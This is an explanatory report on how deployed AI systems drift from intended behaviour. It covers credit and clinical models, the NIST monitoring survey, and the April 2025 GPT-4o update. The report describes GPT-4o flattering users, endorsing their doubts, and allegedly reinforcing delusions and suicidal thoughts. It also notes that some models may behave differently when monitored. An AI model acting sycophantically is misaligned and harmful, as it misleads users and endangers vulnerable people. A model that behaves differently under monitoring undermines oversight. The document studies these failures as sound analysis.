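# How Deployed AI Systems Depart from Their Intended Behaviour, and How the Gap Is Documented

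## What "intended behaviour" means for a deployed AI system

Before deploying an AI system, an organisation usually approves it based on a written design, a set of decision criteria and test results. The system's *intended behaviour* is the behaviour these set out. In use, the system may behave differently, either from the first day or after years of working as intended. The difference matters to people whose loans, prices, job applications or medical care depend on the system, and to judges, who may have to determine what a system did and whether anyone had agreed to it.

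Suppose a bank's developers build a model that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default, based on the applicant's income, debts and repayment history. (A *model* here is a mathematical procedure that turns inputs into an estimate, a ranking or, for a language model, text.) The bank's credit committee reads the design, agrees the list of inputs, sets a cut-off score, and looks at how well the model predicted past loans that the developers had kept out of its training data. The committee then approves the model, and the bank starts using it on real applicants, which engineers call *deployment*. The *deployed system* includes the model, the data feeds that supply its inputs, the cut-off, any additional rules, and the staff who can overrule a score.

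Even if the bank changes none of this, the system's behaviour may still depart from what was approved, because conditions change. In a recession, people with the same incomes and debts default more often than before, so a score that once meant a 3 per cent risk may now mean 6 per cent. Or the bank may begin to attract students, although the old data included hardly anyone like them.

People also change the system. An engineer might switch to a new supplier of credit histories that records a missing value as zero, or a manager might lower the cut-off to meet a quarterly target. Each change may look minor, but it means the committee's test results are for an earlier version of the system.

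A gap can also exist on the day of approval if the model applies a *decision criterion* (any factor, weight, threshold or rule that affects the outcome) that nobody reviewed. The committee agreed on a list of inputs but did not see how training would combine them. If most people with short repayment histories are recent immigrants, the model may in effect mark down immigrants by using short history as a *proxy* (a measurable quantity that stands in for something else). That is an *unapproved criterion*, and an accuracy test can miss it because the proxy may predict default quite well.

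In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced a 2011 text, three American bank regulators advise banks that use models of this kind to start with a clear statement of purpose, test whether the model performs as intended, and keep checking it as products, clients and market conditions change. They warn that even a sound model becomes risky when a bank misapplies it. Their definition of a model excludes simple deterministic rules, so the guidance may not cover a simple cut-off, even though the cut-off decides who gets the loan. The guidance also excludes generative AI and is not enforceable in itself. One of the three agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models the same day. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces the withdrawal and promises a request for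 information on banks' use of AI.

### Baselines and drift

To notice a departure, the bank needs a *baseline*, which is the measured behaviour of the approved version. For example, it might accept 60 per cent of applicants, of whom 3 per cent default within a year. *Model drift* is any later change in the deployed model's performance or behaviour, whatever the cause. *Data drift* is a change in the inputs while their link to the outcome stays the same, as with the students. *Concept drift* is a change in the link itself, as in the recession. A language model shows *behavioural drift* when it begins to answer the same requests differently because someone has changed its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its instructions, its settings or the software that runs it.

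A baseline records what a system did, which may not be what anyone wanted. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how often OpenAI's models complied with the company's written rules, using 596 short test conversations covering 225 clauses. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers, and its own scored highest, with 89 per cent compliance, compared with 87 per cent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking and 72 per cent for GPT-4o. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously because they did not weight the conversations by importance or by how often such requests occur. Still, no model came near full compliance. A new version that matched GPT-5.4 Thinking's baseline exactly would therefore show no drift but would repeat all its failures.

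### Where the intention is written down

The lender's intention is spread across several documents, which may not agree. The statement of purpose may commit the bank to judging applicants only on their ability to repay, while the test results show that the model refuses self-employed applicants more often than employees with the same record. If the committee signed both, it is hard to say afterwards whether the higher refusal rate was intended. A bank that buys its model may not have all the documents because, as the Federal Reserve notes, some of the code, data and method may be proprietary to the vendor.

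For language models, intended behaviour may also be set out in a model specification or a system prompt. A *model specification* is a developer's general statement of how its models should behave. A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that an operator, such as a shop with a customer-service chatbot, gives the model before the user's first message. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions in a chain of command: root rules, which nobody can override; OpenAI's system-level rules; instructions from developers (OpenAI's name for operators who build on its models); instructions from users; and guidelines, which context alone can override. Higher-ranked instructions override lower-ranked ones, and at equal rank a later message overrides an earlier one. If two root principles conflict, the model should default to inaction.

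Even so, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the specification describes the model and not the entire product, which also includes memory, custom instructions and monitoring. No single public document therefore describes all of the intended behaviour of ChatGPT as a deployed system.

Ranking also does little to resolve a conflict between two standing clauses of the same rank. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) searched the August 2026 version of the Model Spec for such conflicts. They broke the text into 405 rules and grouped rules of equal rank that govern related behaviour. A language model then searched each group for a concrete situation in which no answer could satisfy two of the rules at once. It found 13 candidate conflicts, and two human reviewers accepted five of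 them.

In one of the five cases, a developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", to feed into another program. One user-level rule requires output without comment, and another requires the assistant to point out false premises. In another case, local law forbids the model to disclose something or to admit the omission, while the Model Spec requires it to indicate any such omission. The case of a parent who asks for reassurance after putting a child at risk is weaker, because one of the two rules only permits politeness, so an assistant that withholds the reassurance breaks neither. OpenAI's staff responded positively to the five reports, and the company revised the Model Spec again on 29 October 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

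Other clauses allow several readings. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following an instruction and giving sound business advice, and compared the answers of twelve models. Three models then judged whether five OpenAI models' answers to samples of these requests complied with the Model Spec. All five failed together on 1.1 per cent of requests in a random sample, and on 5.1 per cent of requests where they had disagreed strongly with one another. Zhang and colleagues trace such cases to contradictions and ambiguities in the spec.

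Xie and colleagues object that models may disagree because of their training, regardless of what the specification says, and that models won't disagree over a flaw they all resolve the same way. This is a fair objection to using disagreement to detect flaws in a specification, but it does less to explain another result. Any two of the three judges, given the same specification, agreed only about 70 per cent of the time, and much of the disagreement came from different readings of its wording. Anyone who has to decide afterwards whether a system complied with its specification faces the same difficulty.

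### Four situations that look alike

When a system does something unwelcome, the cause may be the system itself, its design, something the design doesn't cover, or what someone told the public about it. These causes have different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them.

A deployed system can depart from its developer's design. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a problem under two of its settings because users preferred faster responses. The change also accidentally reduced a third setting, "Extended". Nobody disputed what OpenAI had intended, and OpenAI restored the setting on 4 February, as recorded in its *Model Release Notes*.

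Restoring the approved version does not help when the system is already following a bad design. If the lender's committee had knowingly approved postcode as an input, and the model then refused sound borrowers in poor districts, the model would still pass every check against the design. To fix the problem, the committee would have to change the criterion.

Often the design does not cover the behaviour in question. In October 2025 OpenAI extended the Model Spec's section on self-harm to signs of delusions and mania, and added a section on users who come to rely emotionally on the assistant. An answer from the month before could hardly have broken guidance that was not yet published, though it may have done just as much harm. Unstated requirements also make a system fragile. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, found that language models often meet requirements that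 a prompt leaves out (41.1 per cent of the time), but that such prompts are twice as likely to give worse results after a change of model or wording. Stating every requirement did not reliably solve the problem, because requirements can conflict and models can follow only a limited number of instructions well.

The remaining possibility is that the system follows its design but the public description is false. Suppose the lender's website promises that an applicant's address plays no part in the decision, but postcode is on the approved list. The system works as the lender's staff expect. The promise needs correcting, and the people who relied on it may have a claim.

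Developers of language models guard against this charge. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as partly a target and "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document's ideals. OpenAI attributes the shortfall to training, which lags behind revisions of the text, can accidentally teach the wrong thing, and cannot cover every situation. A model may also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then fail in new situations, a problem much like the lender's unapproved criterion.

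One event can fall into two of these categories. For 25 days in early 2026, users who chose "Extended" got less than the label had previously meant, so a broken design had also made a description misleading. A *deviation record*, a dated entry on a departure and how it was handled, therefore has to state separately what was intended and what people observed.

### What NIST found about current practice

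Rao, Keller and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) surveyed how organisations watch for such departures. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4, March 2026) draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts from academia and industry took part in the workshops, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks and passages from the papers into six categories of monitoring.

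| Category | What it checks | Difficulties that participants or papers raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Setting baselines and thresholds; detecting drift; too little reliable data on correct answers |
| Operational | Whether service stays consistent | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Whether outputs are clear and of high quality | Little research on how people and systems influence each other; users ignore surveys |
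| Security | Whether the system resists attack and misuse | Some models may behave differently under monitoring |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Complex, changing rules; little tracking of breaches of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system promotes human flourishing | No settled measures of benefit; hard to follow models that anyone can download |

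The lender's problem falls mainly under functionality, where participants worried less about what to measure than about how to measure it. Correct answers are scarce in lending because the bank learns whether a borrower repays only after months or years, and never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Until loan outcomes are known, the bank can see that scores have shifted but not whether they have become wrong.

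Other barriers apply to all six categories. The field lacks trusted standards for methods and tools, and a metric that suits one use may mean little in another. The model's developer, the company that hosts it and the business that uses it each hold part of the information, and privacy law or trade secrecy can stop them from pooling it. Vendors release new features faster than their customers can check them. Monitoring takes money, computing power and scarce staff. Firms under competitive pressure have little incentive to report their own incidents. Even a careful check gives uncertain results when a system can respond to the same task in two different ways.

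Rao and colleagues conclude that people across the field agree monitoring is needed, but that best practices, validated methods and common terms are still "nascent". Their own material supports the point about terms. Each public database of AI incidents has its own criteria for what to include, and one participant asked how monitoring differed from an audit. Detecting deceptive behaviour is a "barrier" in the full document but a "gap" in *New Report*, NIST's web summary of it.

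The verdict on methods should be treated more cautiously. NIST focused on generative AI, while banks have long compared the predictions of scoring models with actual repayments. One paper in the review suggests that useful monitoring methods may already exist under other names. The survey also collects expert opinion, drawn from unrecorded workshops and papers dated no later than June 2025. It shows which difficulties practitioners raise, but does not measure how often deployed systems depart from their intended behaviour or test which methods detect those departures.

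## How predictive models drift when the data change

A little probability notation makes the difference between data drift and concept drift exact, and brings out a third kind of change, label shift. Let X stand for the inputs to the lender's model and Y for the outcome (default or repayment). The *joint distribution*, P(X,Y), is how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs. It factors in two ways:

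P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)P(X) = P(X|Y)P(Y)

P(X) is the mix of applicants. P(Y|X), which the lender's model estimates, is the chance that an applicant with given inputs will default. P(Y) is the overall default rate, and P(X|Y) is the typical profile of defaulters and of repayers. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of change according to which of these factors shifts.

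| Change | What moves | What stays fixed | At the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data drift (or covariate shift) | The mix of inputs | The link | More students apply, but each kind of applicant defaults as often as before |
| Label shift | The overall outcome rate | The profile of each outcome group | Defaults become more common, but defaulters look like earlier defaulters |
| Concept drift | The link | The mix of inputs | The same kinds of people apply, but a rise in interest rates makes the heavily indebted default more often |

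Sources classify types of drift differently. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), a review by an expert group at the UK medicines regulator, counts label shift as a form of data drift. It also classifies a changed decision threshold as concept drift, although changing the threshold alters the system and not the relationship between inputs and outcome.

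Real events often mix the three. In Rotalinti and colleagues' example, COVID-19 vaccination made the disease rarer and also weakened the link between infection and death. Label shift also changes the link between inputs and outcomes. If defaults become more common while the profiles of defaulters and non-defaulters stay the same, an applicant with any given profile is more likely to default. Separating label shift from other concept drift is useful because one simple correction can repair it.

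### A changing mix of cases

Suppose a model is wrong on 5 per cent of cases in group A and 20 per cent in group B. When B makes up 10 per cent of cases, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 6.5 per cent. If B grows to 40 per cent of cases, the overall rate rises to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 11 per cent. The model has not changed and neither group has become harder to predict, but anyone who looked only at the overall rate would think the model had deteriorated.

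Developers can sometimes repair data drift by *reweighting*, which means retraining on the old data but counting each example in proportion to how much more or less common its type has become. Here each case from B would count four times (40/10) and each case from A two-thirds of a time (60/90). This helps if the original model was less accurate on B because training favoured the more numerous A. It does little if the inputs contain hardly any information about B's outcomes, as when most people in B have short credit histories. Reweighting also makes the model depend heavily on a few old cases, and the bank still needs new examples for any type of applicant missing from the old data.

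### More defaults than expected

Now suppose the lender approves 5,000 loans and expects 4 per cent of them, or 200, to default. Instead, 7 per cent default, or 350 loans, which is 150 more than expected. If loans default independently, the total would typically differ from 200 by only about 14 by chance.

The cause of the gap depends partly on where the 4 per cent came from. If it was last year's default rate, a riskier mix of borrowers could explain the gap. If it was the average of the model's predictions for these same 5,000 people, a riskier mix would have raised the prediction too. In that case, the link has changed, the inputs were faulty, or the model was already wrong about a kind of borrower who has since become more common.

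If the cause is pure label shift, the bank can correct every prediction without retraining. It converts each predicted risk to odds, multiplies by the ratio of the new overall odds of default to the old, and converts back. The overall odds have risen from 4/96 to 7/93, a factor of about 1.8, so a borrower with a predicted risk of 3 per cent has a corrected risk of about 5.3 per cent. A bank that wants to refuse anyone above a 10 per cent risk would have to refuse anyone whose uncorrected score is above about 5.8 per cent. The order of applicants from safest to riskiest does not change.

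*Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) describes a similar repair to a model that predicts a heart complication of Kawasaki disease. The complication occurred in 2.4 per cent of one group of patients and 9.7 per cent of another, so the predicted risks were wrong. The researchers adjusted only the model's intercept, the constant that raises or lowers everyone's odds together.

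That correction fails if some borrowers have become much riskier and others have not. Reweighting the old loans fails too, because they all reflect the old link. The bank has to retrain on loans made since the change, after waiting to see which of them default. Investors have sued Opendoor, which buys and resells homes, and Upstart, a lending platform, over models that they say misjudged changing markets.

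### Changed fields and broken feeds

The data a model receives can change even when the people or events they describe have not. If a supplier starts sending monthly income in a field that used to hold annual income, someone who earns £36,000 a year appears to earn £3,000. The model's prediction is then based on the wrong income, even though the rule it learned is still sound. A data feed can also stop updating and repeat yesterday's values, or arrive after the model has made its prediction.

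Such faults can look just like concept drift to an error monitor, but they need a different remedy. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* that corrupted inputs leave the true relation intact, so adapting to them is "an error rather than a repair". If the bank retrained on the mislabelled incomes, the new model would fit the wrong unit and then fail when the supplier fixed the field. The bank should instead convert or restore the field and leave the model unchanged.

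Changes in equipment can have the same effect. Rotalinti and colleagues cite an evaluation by de Vries and colleagues of an AI system that reads mammograms. A routine software update to the scanner altered the images and tripled the proportion of women the system would have recalled for further tests, although the AI model had not changed.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody altered the models or their thresholds. Lower accuracy was associated far more strongly with missing inputs, late data and changes in which inputs were available than with patient demographics. In the system that predicted which inpatients would deteriorate, the missing inputs included recent vital signs and laboratory results still pending when the model ran.

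Kopanitsa measured two properties that often change separately. *Discrimination* is how well a model ranks cases. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that the model scores a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. *Calibration* is how well predicted risks match observed frequencies. In the deterioration model, the AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81 in the first six months, while the calibration slope, ideally 1, fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and later to 0.71. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. The study is observational and covers a single organisation, so it can't show that missing data caused the decline, but the association held when Kopanitsa left out any one of the four systems.

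### Models that change what they predict

People may also adapt to a model. If applicants learn that a low card balance improves their score, some will pay off their cards with borrowed money the week before they apply. The bank's use of the model has then weakened the link between a low balance and repayment. *Cyberism Perception–Interaction Layer* (2026), a conceptual paper on sensors, describes a similar case in which a driver who gets too many needless warnings may start to ignore them or turn them off, which changes the data that the car later collects.

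The lender's own decisions also determine which loans it can later use as training data. Suppose the model estimates that students have a 9 per cent risk of default when the true figure is 5 per cent, and the cut-off is 8 per cent. The lender refuses them, so it never sees whether they would have repaid and can't correct the mistake when it retrains the model. Now suppose loan officers overrule the model for the few students who have a wealthy guarantor, which the model doesn't take as an input. Only 2 per cent of these students default. A model retrained on their loans would estimate a 2 per cent risk for all students and approve them, but 5 per cent would default. The lender could weaken this loop by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, and accepting the losses.

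Similar loops arise wherever people act on predictions. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of house-price algorithms, whose predictions can influence the prices they later predict. Researchers call this *performative prediction*.

In medicine, a useful model can look inaccurate because doctors act on its warnings. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, which prevent the drop, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk. If developers then retrain it on these records, it may come to associate the warning signs with low risk. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) calls this danger "updating away useful signals"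 and treats it as unsolved. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (2024) reports the same complication in developing a new emergency-admission score in Scotland, because family doctors could already see the previous version's scores and might act on them.

The opposite error is harder to notice. Doctors might withhold an aggressive treatment from patients who a model predicts will die, including some who would have survived with it. Those patients then die, so the model looks accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) analyses when this can happen, and finds that a drop in discrimination after deployment may mean the model is helping. A comparison with the baseline can therefore mislead in either direction once people act on the predictions.

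### Drift measured in medical systems

The US Veterans Health Administration scores each veteran in primary care on their risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores with the original formula for each December from 2016 to 2020 and checked who had gone into hospital or died by the following March. They used 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans.

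Little changed before the pandemic. Over the whole period, the proportion of veterans who went into hospital or died fell from 3.8 to 3.0 per cent. Among veterans in the top tenth of scores, that proportion (the *positive predictive value*) fell from 18.3 to 14.3 per cent. The false positive rate rose, which amounted to 18,288 more false alarms. Overall accuracy and AUC stayed stable, but accuracy was a poor guide because about 88 per cent of veterans were low-risk people whom the score had correctly left unflagged.

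Kolla and colleagues attribute the drift to the outcome becoming rarer and to changes in inputs such as clinic visits and telehealth. Judging by their figures, the rarer outcome seems to explain nearly all of the fall in positive predictive value. The score is a percentile rank, so the top tenth contains the same number of people however many fall ill. The share of veterans with the outcome who were in that group barely changed, from 48.4 per cent at the start to 47.8 per cent at the end. Recalibration wouldn't have helped, because it preserves the order of the scores and the same people would have stayed in the top tenth. Some veterans counted as false alarms may have needed care, because some sick people probably avoided hospital during the pandemic.

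The drift also affected a figure that officials use to track care. The share of high-risk veterans who received a palliative care visit barely changed, from 2.9 per cent in 2018 to 2.8 per cent in 2020. But among those visited, the share who neither went into hospital nor died within 90 days rose from 61 to 69 per cent.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) detected a shift before it could affect patients. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes their trial of Google's mammogram reader at 12 London screening sites in 2023, in which the AI did not influence care. They had set its threshold with images from 2016. At the two services that run the sites, the AI would have recalled 11.3 and 12.3 per cent of women, compared with 3.8 and 5.3 per cent for the first human reader. After about two weeks the team raised the threshold, and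 the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7 and 10 per cent.

AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new images, so the model still ranked women well, but the threshold no longer fitted. The team could see the excess recalls within weeks because counting recalls doesn't require knowing who has cancer. The 73 cancers among 9,266 women were too few to tell whether detection had changed. New equipment may have contributed to the excess recalls. In the team's earlier study of older images, the AI recalled 10.9 per cent of women scanned on a newer machine and 6.3 per cent of those scanned on its predecessor.

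Small errors in individual risk predictions can also add up. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on emergency visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017, then tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. AUC was slightly higher in the later years than in training (0.875 against 0.860). But when they summed the predicted admissions to forecast how many beds the hospital would need, they were off by an average of 7.42 beds a day, compared with almost none in training. With about 208 visits a day, this is an error of 3.6 percentage points per visit, which is easy to miss in any one prediction.

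### When drift is harmless

A lot of drift needs no response. If a lender attracts more high earners and the model estimates their risk correctly, the lender approves more people and the predictions stay accurate. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. When two hospitals upgraded their troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, the team's statistical check found no shift and the change was harmless. At another hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests. The team detected both changes, and the model performed worse for several groups of patients. For people with respiratory disease, its AUC fell by 0.12.

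Rotalinti and colleagues classify drift by speed, size, cause and impact to decide whether to act. Abrupt drift appears within days or weeks, and gradual drift may take five to ten years. Size has no universal unit. It could be a fall in AUC, a rise in calibration error, or the number of patients whose treatment would change. Clinical and technical experts should look for the cause together. Impact includes harm to patients, legal duties, data protection, unequal effects on protected groups and extra work for staff.

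Under this scheme, a sudden and large drift in a diagnostic system may justify suspending it, while a slow and small drift in a screening tool may need only closer monitoring and a planned recalibration. Drift below some level has no clinical effect and needs no action, but the review does not set that level because it depends on how the model is used. Even when a model is well calibrated, a change in the mix of patients may push more of them over the treatment threshold than the clinic can handle.

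### Retraining on a schedule

In the Australian hospital, retraining every few months, whether or not anything had gone wrong, cut the average error to between 4 and 4.5 beds a day. Quarterly retraining worked no better than half-yearly retraining. The bed error still grew over the six years, and Williams and colleagues suspect that recent changes carried too little weight because each new model learned from all the earlier data.

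Each retraining also produces a model that nobody has yet approved. It may rank applicants differently, so that the same cut-off accepts different people, or it may rely on a proxy that the old model ignored. Recent data can also be incomplete. A bank that retrains every January on the previous year's loans will include December loans that have had only a few weeks to default. If the bank counts these loans as repaid, the new model will associate whatever was common among December's borrowers with a lower risk of default.

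Lighter updates can also cause instability. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared ways of maintaining a credit model on 1.35 million loans made between 2007 and 2018. Yearly retraining ranked borrowers best. Yearly recalibration reduced the average calibration error, but performance varied more from year to year than when the model was left unchanged, perhaps because each correction partly fitted the previous year's noise. The evidence is thin because it comes from one dataset with nine yearly results, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The data also include only loans that a lender had granted, so they can't show how any of these policies would have performed on applicants the lender refused.

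One safeguard is to try a retrained model on a fraction of cases first and go back to the old model if the new one does worse. Sadeghian and colleagues built a system that does this and compared it with six simpler policies on 13 data streams, but it did not perform best overall. When retraining took few resources, policies that retrained frequently tended to do better, and removing the trial stage improved results on 11 of the 13 streams.

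One drawback is that, with the system's default settings, about 6,390 cases pass between a change in the data and the end of the trial. If conditions change again sooner, the system never catches up. The comparison also weights all wrong predictions equally and does not account for unreviewed changes in who gets a loan, which would most concern the bank's credit committee.

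## How updates, prompts and settings change a language model's behaviour

People who use a language model often don't know when it has changed, because the company can change the underlying system while keeping the product's name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after adding it to ChatGPT in May 2024. ChatGPT's users saw the name GPT-4o throughout. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a similar replacement in May 2025, when Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro. The new version wrote better code, but some early testers found it worse at other tasks.

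### What can change under one name

A developer sets a language model's weights in two stages, first training a base model on a very large body of text, then adjusting it in *post-training*. At OpenAI, post-training begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate a set of good answers written by people or by other models. *Reinforcement learning* follows. The model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely.

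Each source of ratings is a *reward signal*. OpenAI combines many, which cover things like whether an answer is correct and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec and whether users like it. If engineers add a reward signal or change how much one counts, the next version of the model will behave differently, even though reward signals are not part of the deployed system.

Engineers can change the other layers without further training. The system prompt is the easiest to edit. In 2025, Claude's system prompt was 17,000 words long and contained many patches for problems that arose after release, according to a review by Drew Breunig cited in Platformer. One patch was a statement that Donald Trump was president, added because the model's training data ended in October 2024.

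The *harness* is the software around the model that manages its context, tools and settings. A language model keeps no memory of its own between requests, so the harness sends the earlier conversation again each time the user writes. The model has no access to anything the harness leaves out.

A reasoning setting controls how much reasoning the model writes out before it answers. More reasoning usually gives better answers, but they take longer and cost more. The serving software runs the weights on the company's computers, handles requests from many users at once and picks each word from the probabilities the model computes. A fault in how it picks words could change the answers even if the weights, prompt and settings stayed the same.

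### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up reward

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o *sycophantic*, or too agreeable. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

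The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A signal can lose influence in this way even if nobody changes it. In an invented example, the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, so training favours candour. Engineers then add a signal based on user ratings, which scores the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9, and give it 30 per cent of the total weight. The candid answer now scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68, and the flattering one scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69. The main signal still scores the candid answer 0.2 higher, but training now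 pushes the model towards flattery.

OpenAI's other accounts of the cause are compatible with this one. A shorter post from the same week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams who examined the update found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so in general.

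OpenAI checked the new version, known inside the company as HH, in three ways before the launch. Results were generally good on the *offline evaluations*, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. In an *A/B test*, some users get the new version and others the old, and the company compares the results. Users preferred HH's answers, and four employees told the New York Times that users were also more likely to come back to it daily.

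The A/B test was very unlikely to catch the problem. It measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model that flatters people will tend to do well on these measures. OpenAI had also just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings.

Only the third check raised doubts. Experienced staff talked to the model before release, and some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh a few people's impressions against good figures, and it released the update. It later said this was "the wrong call".

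Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. If they are right, people at the company had identified the problem as sycophancy before launch. OpenAI's written guidelines, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy, and its rival Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

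Users noticed the sycophancy within hours. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI agreed with them, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the model's previous weights, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and says behavioural problems can now block a release.

The rollback restored a model that still departed from its intended behaviour. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March that it described as more balanced. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written on X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. Because the restored system was GG, a comparison that used GG as the baseline would show no drift.

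People had been sending Altman strange emails about their conversations with ChatGPT since March, a month before HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis while talking to the chatbot in 2025. Nine of these people went into hospital and three died. These figures don't measure how much harm the April update did, since it lasted only a few days and the cases span a much longer period. They also don't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

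In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Some users complained that it was cold. The commercial pressure that had favoured HH continued. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

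### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

The lawsuits that followed allege that GPT-4o was a defective or misdescribed product, and do not depend on the few days the April update was live. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued OpenAI in August 2025. In March, before HH was publicly released, their son had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide, and he took his life in April.

In February 2026 the Superior Court in San Francisco coordinated twelve such cases (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. The court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the Raine case among them. According to *Case Update* by the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents plaintiffs,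 the court found that the cases share questions of law and fact. Coordination puts the pretrial work in one court but does not decide whether the claims are right.

A separate case in federal court concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly under ChatGPT's influence. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case or pause it while the state courts dealt with related claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He ruled on whether the cases overlapped enough to justify waiting and did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

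State governments later sued OpenAI as well. Florida filed suit in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight coordinated suits. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the attorneys general mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not. They are seeking civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had introduced parental controls, reminders to take breaks and protections suited to a user's age.

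OpenAI and the states suing it disagree about what it intended. OpenAI describes the sycophancy of April 2025 as an accident that violated its own specification. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that people would trust it and use it more, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Both accounts have some support. OpenAI's written rule was against flattery, but when it chose between versions, it gave more weight to what users liked than to its testers' doubts.

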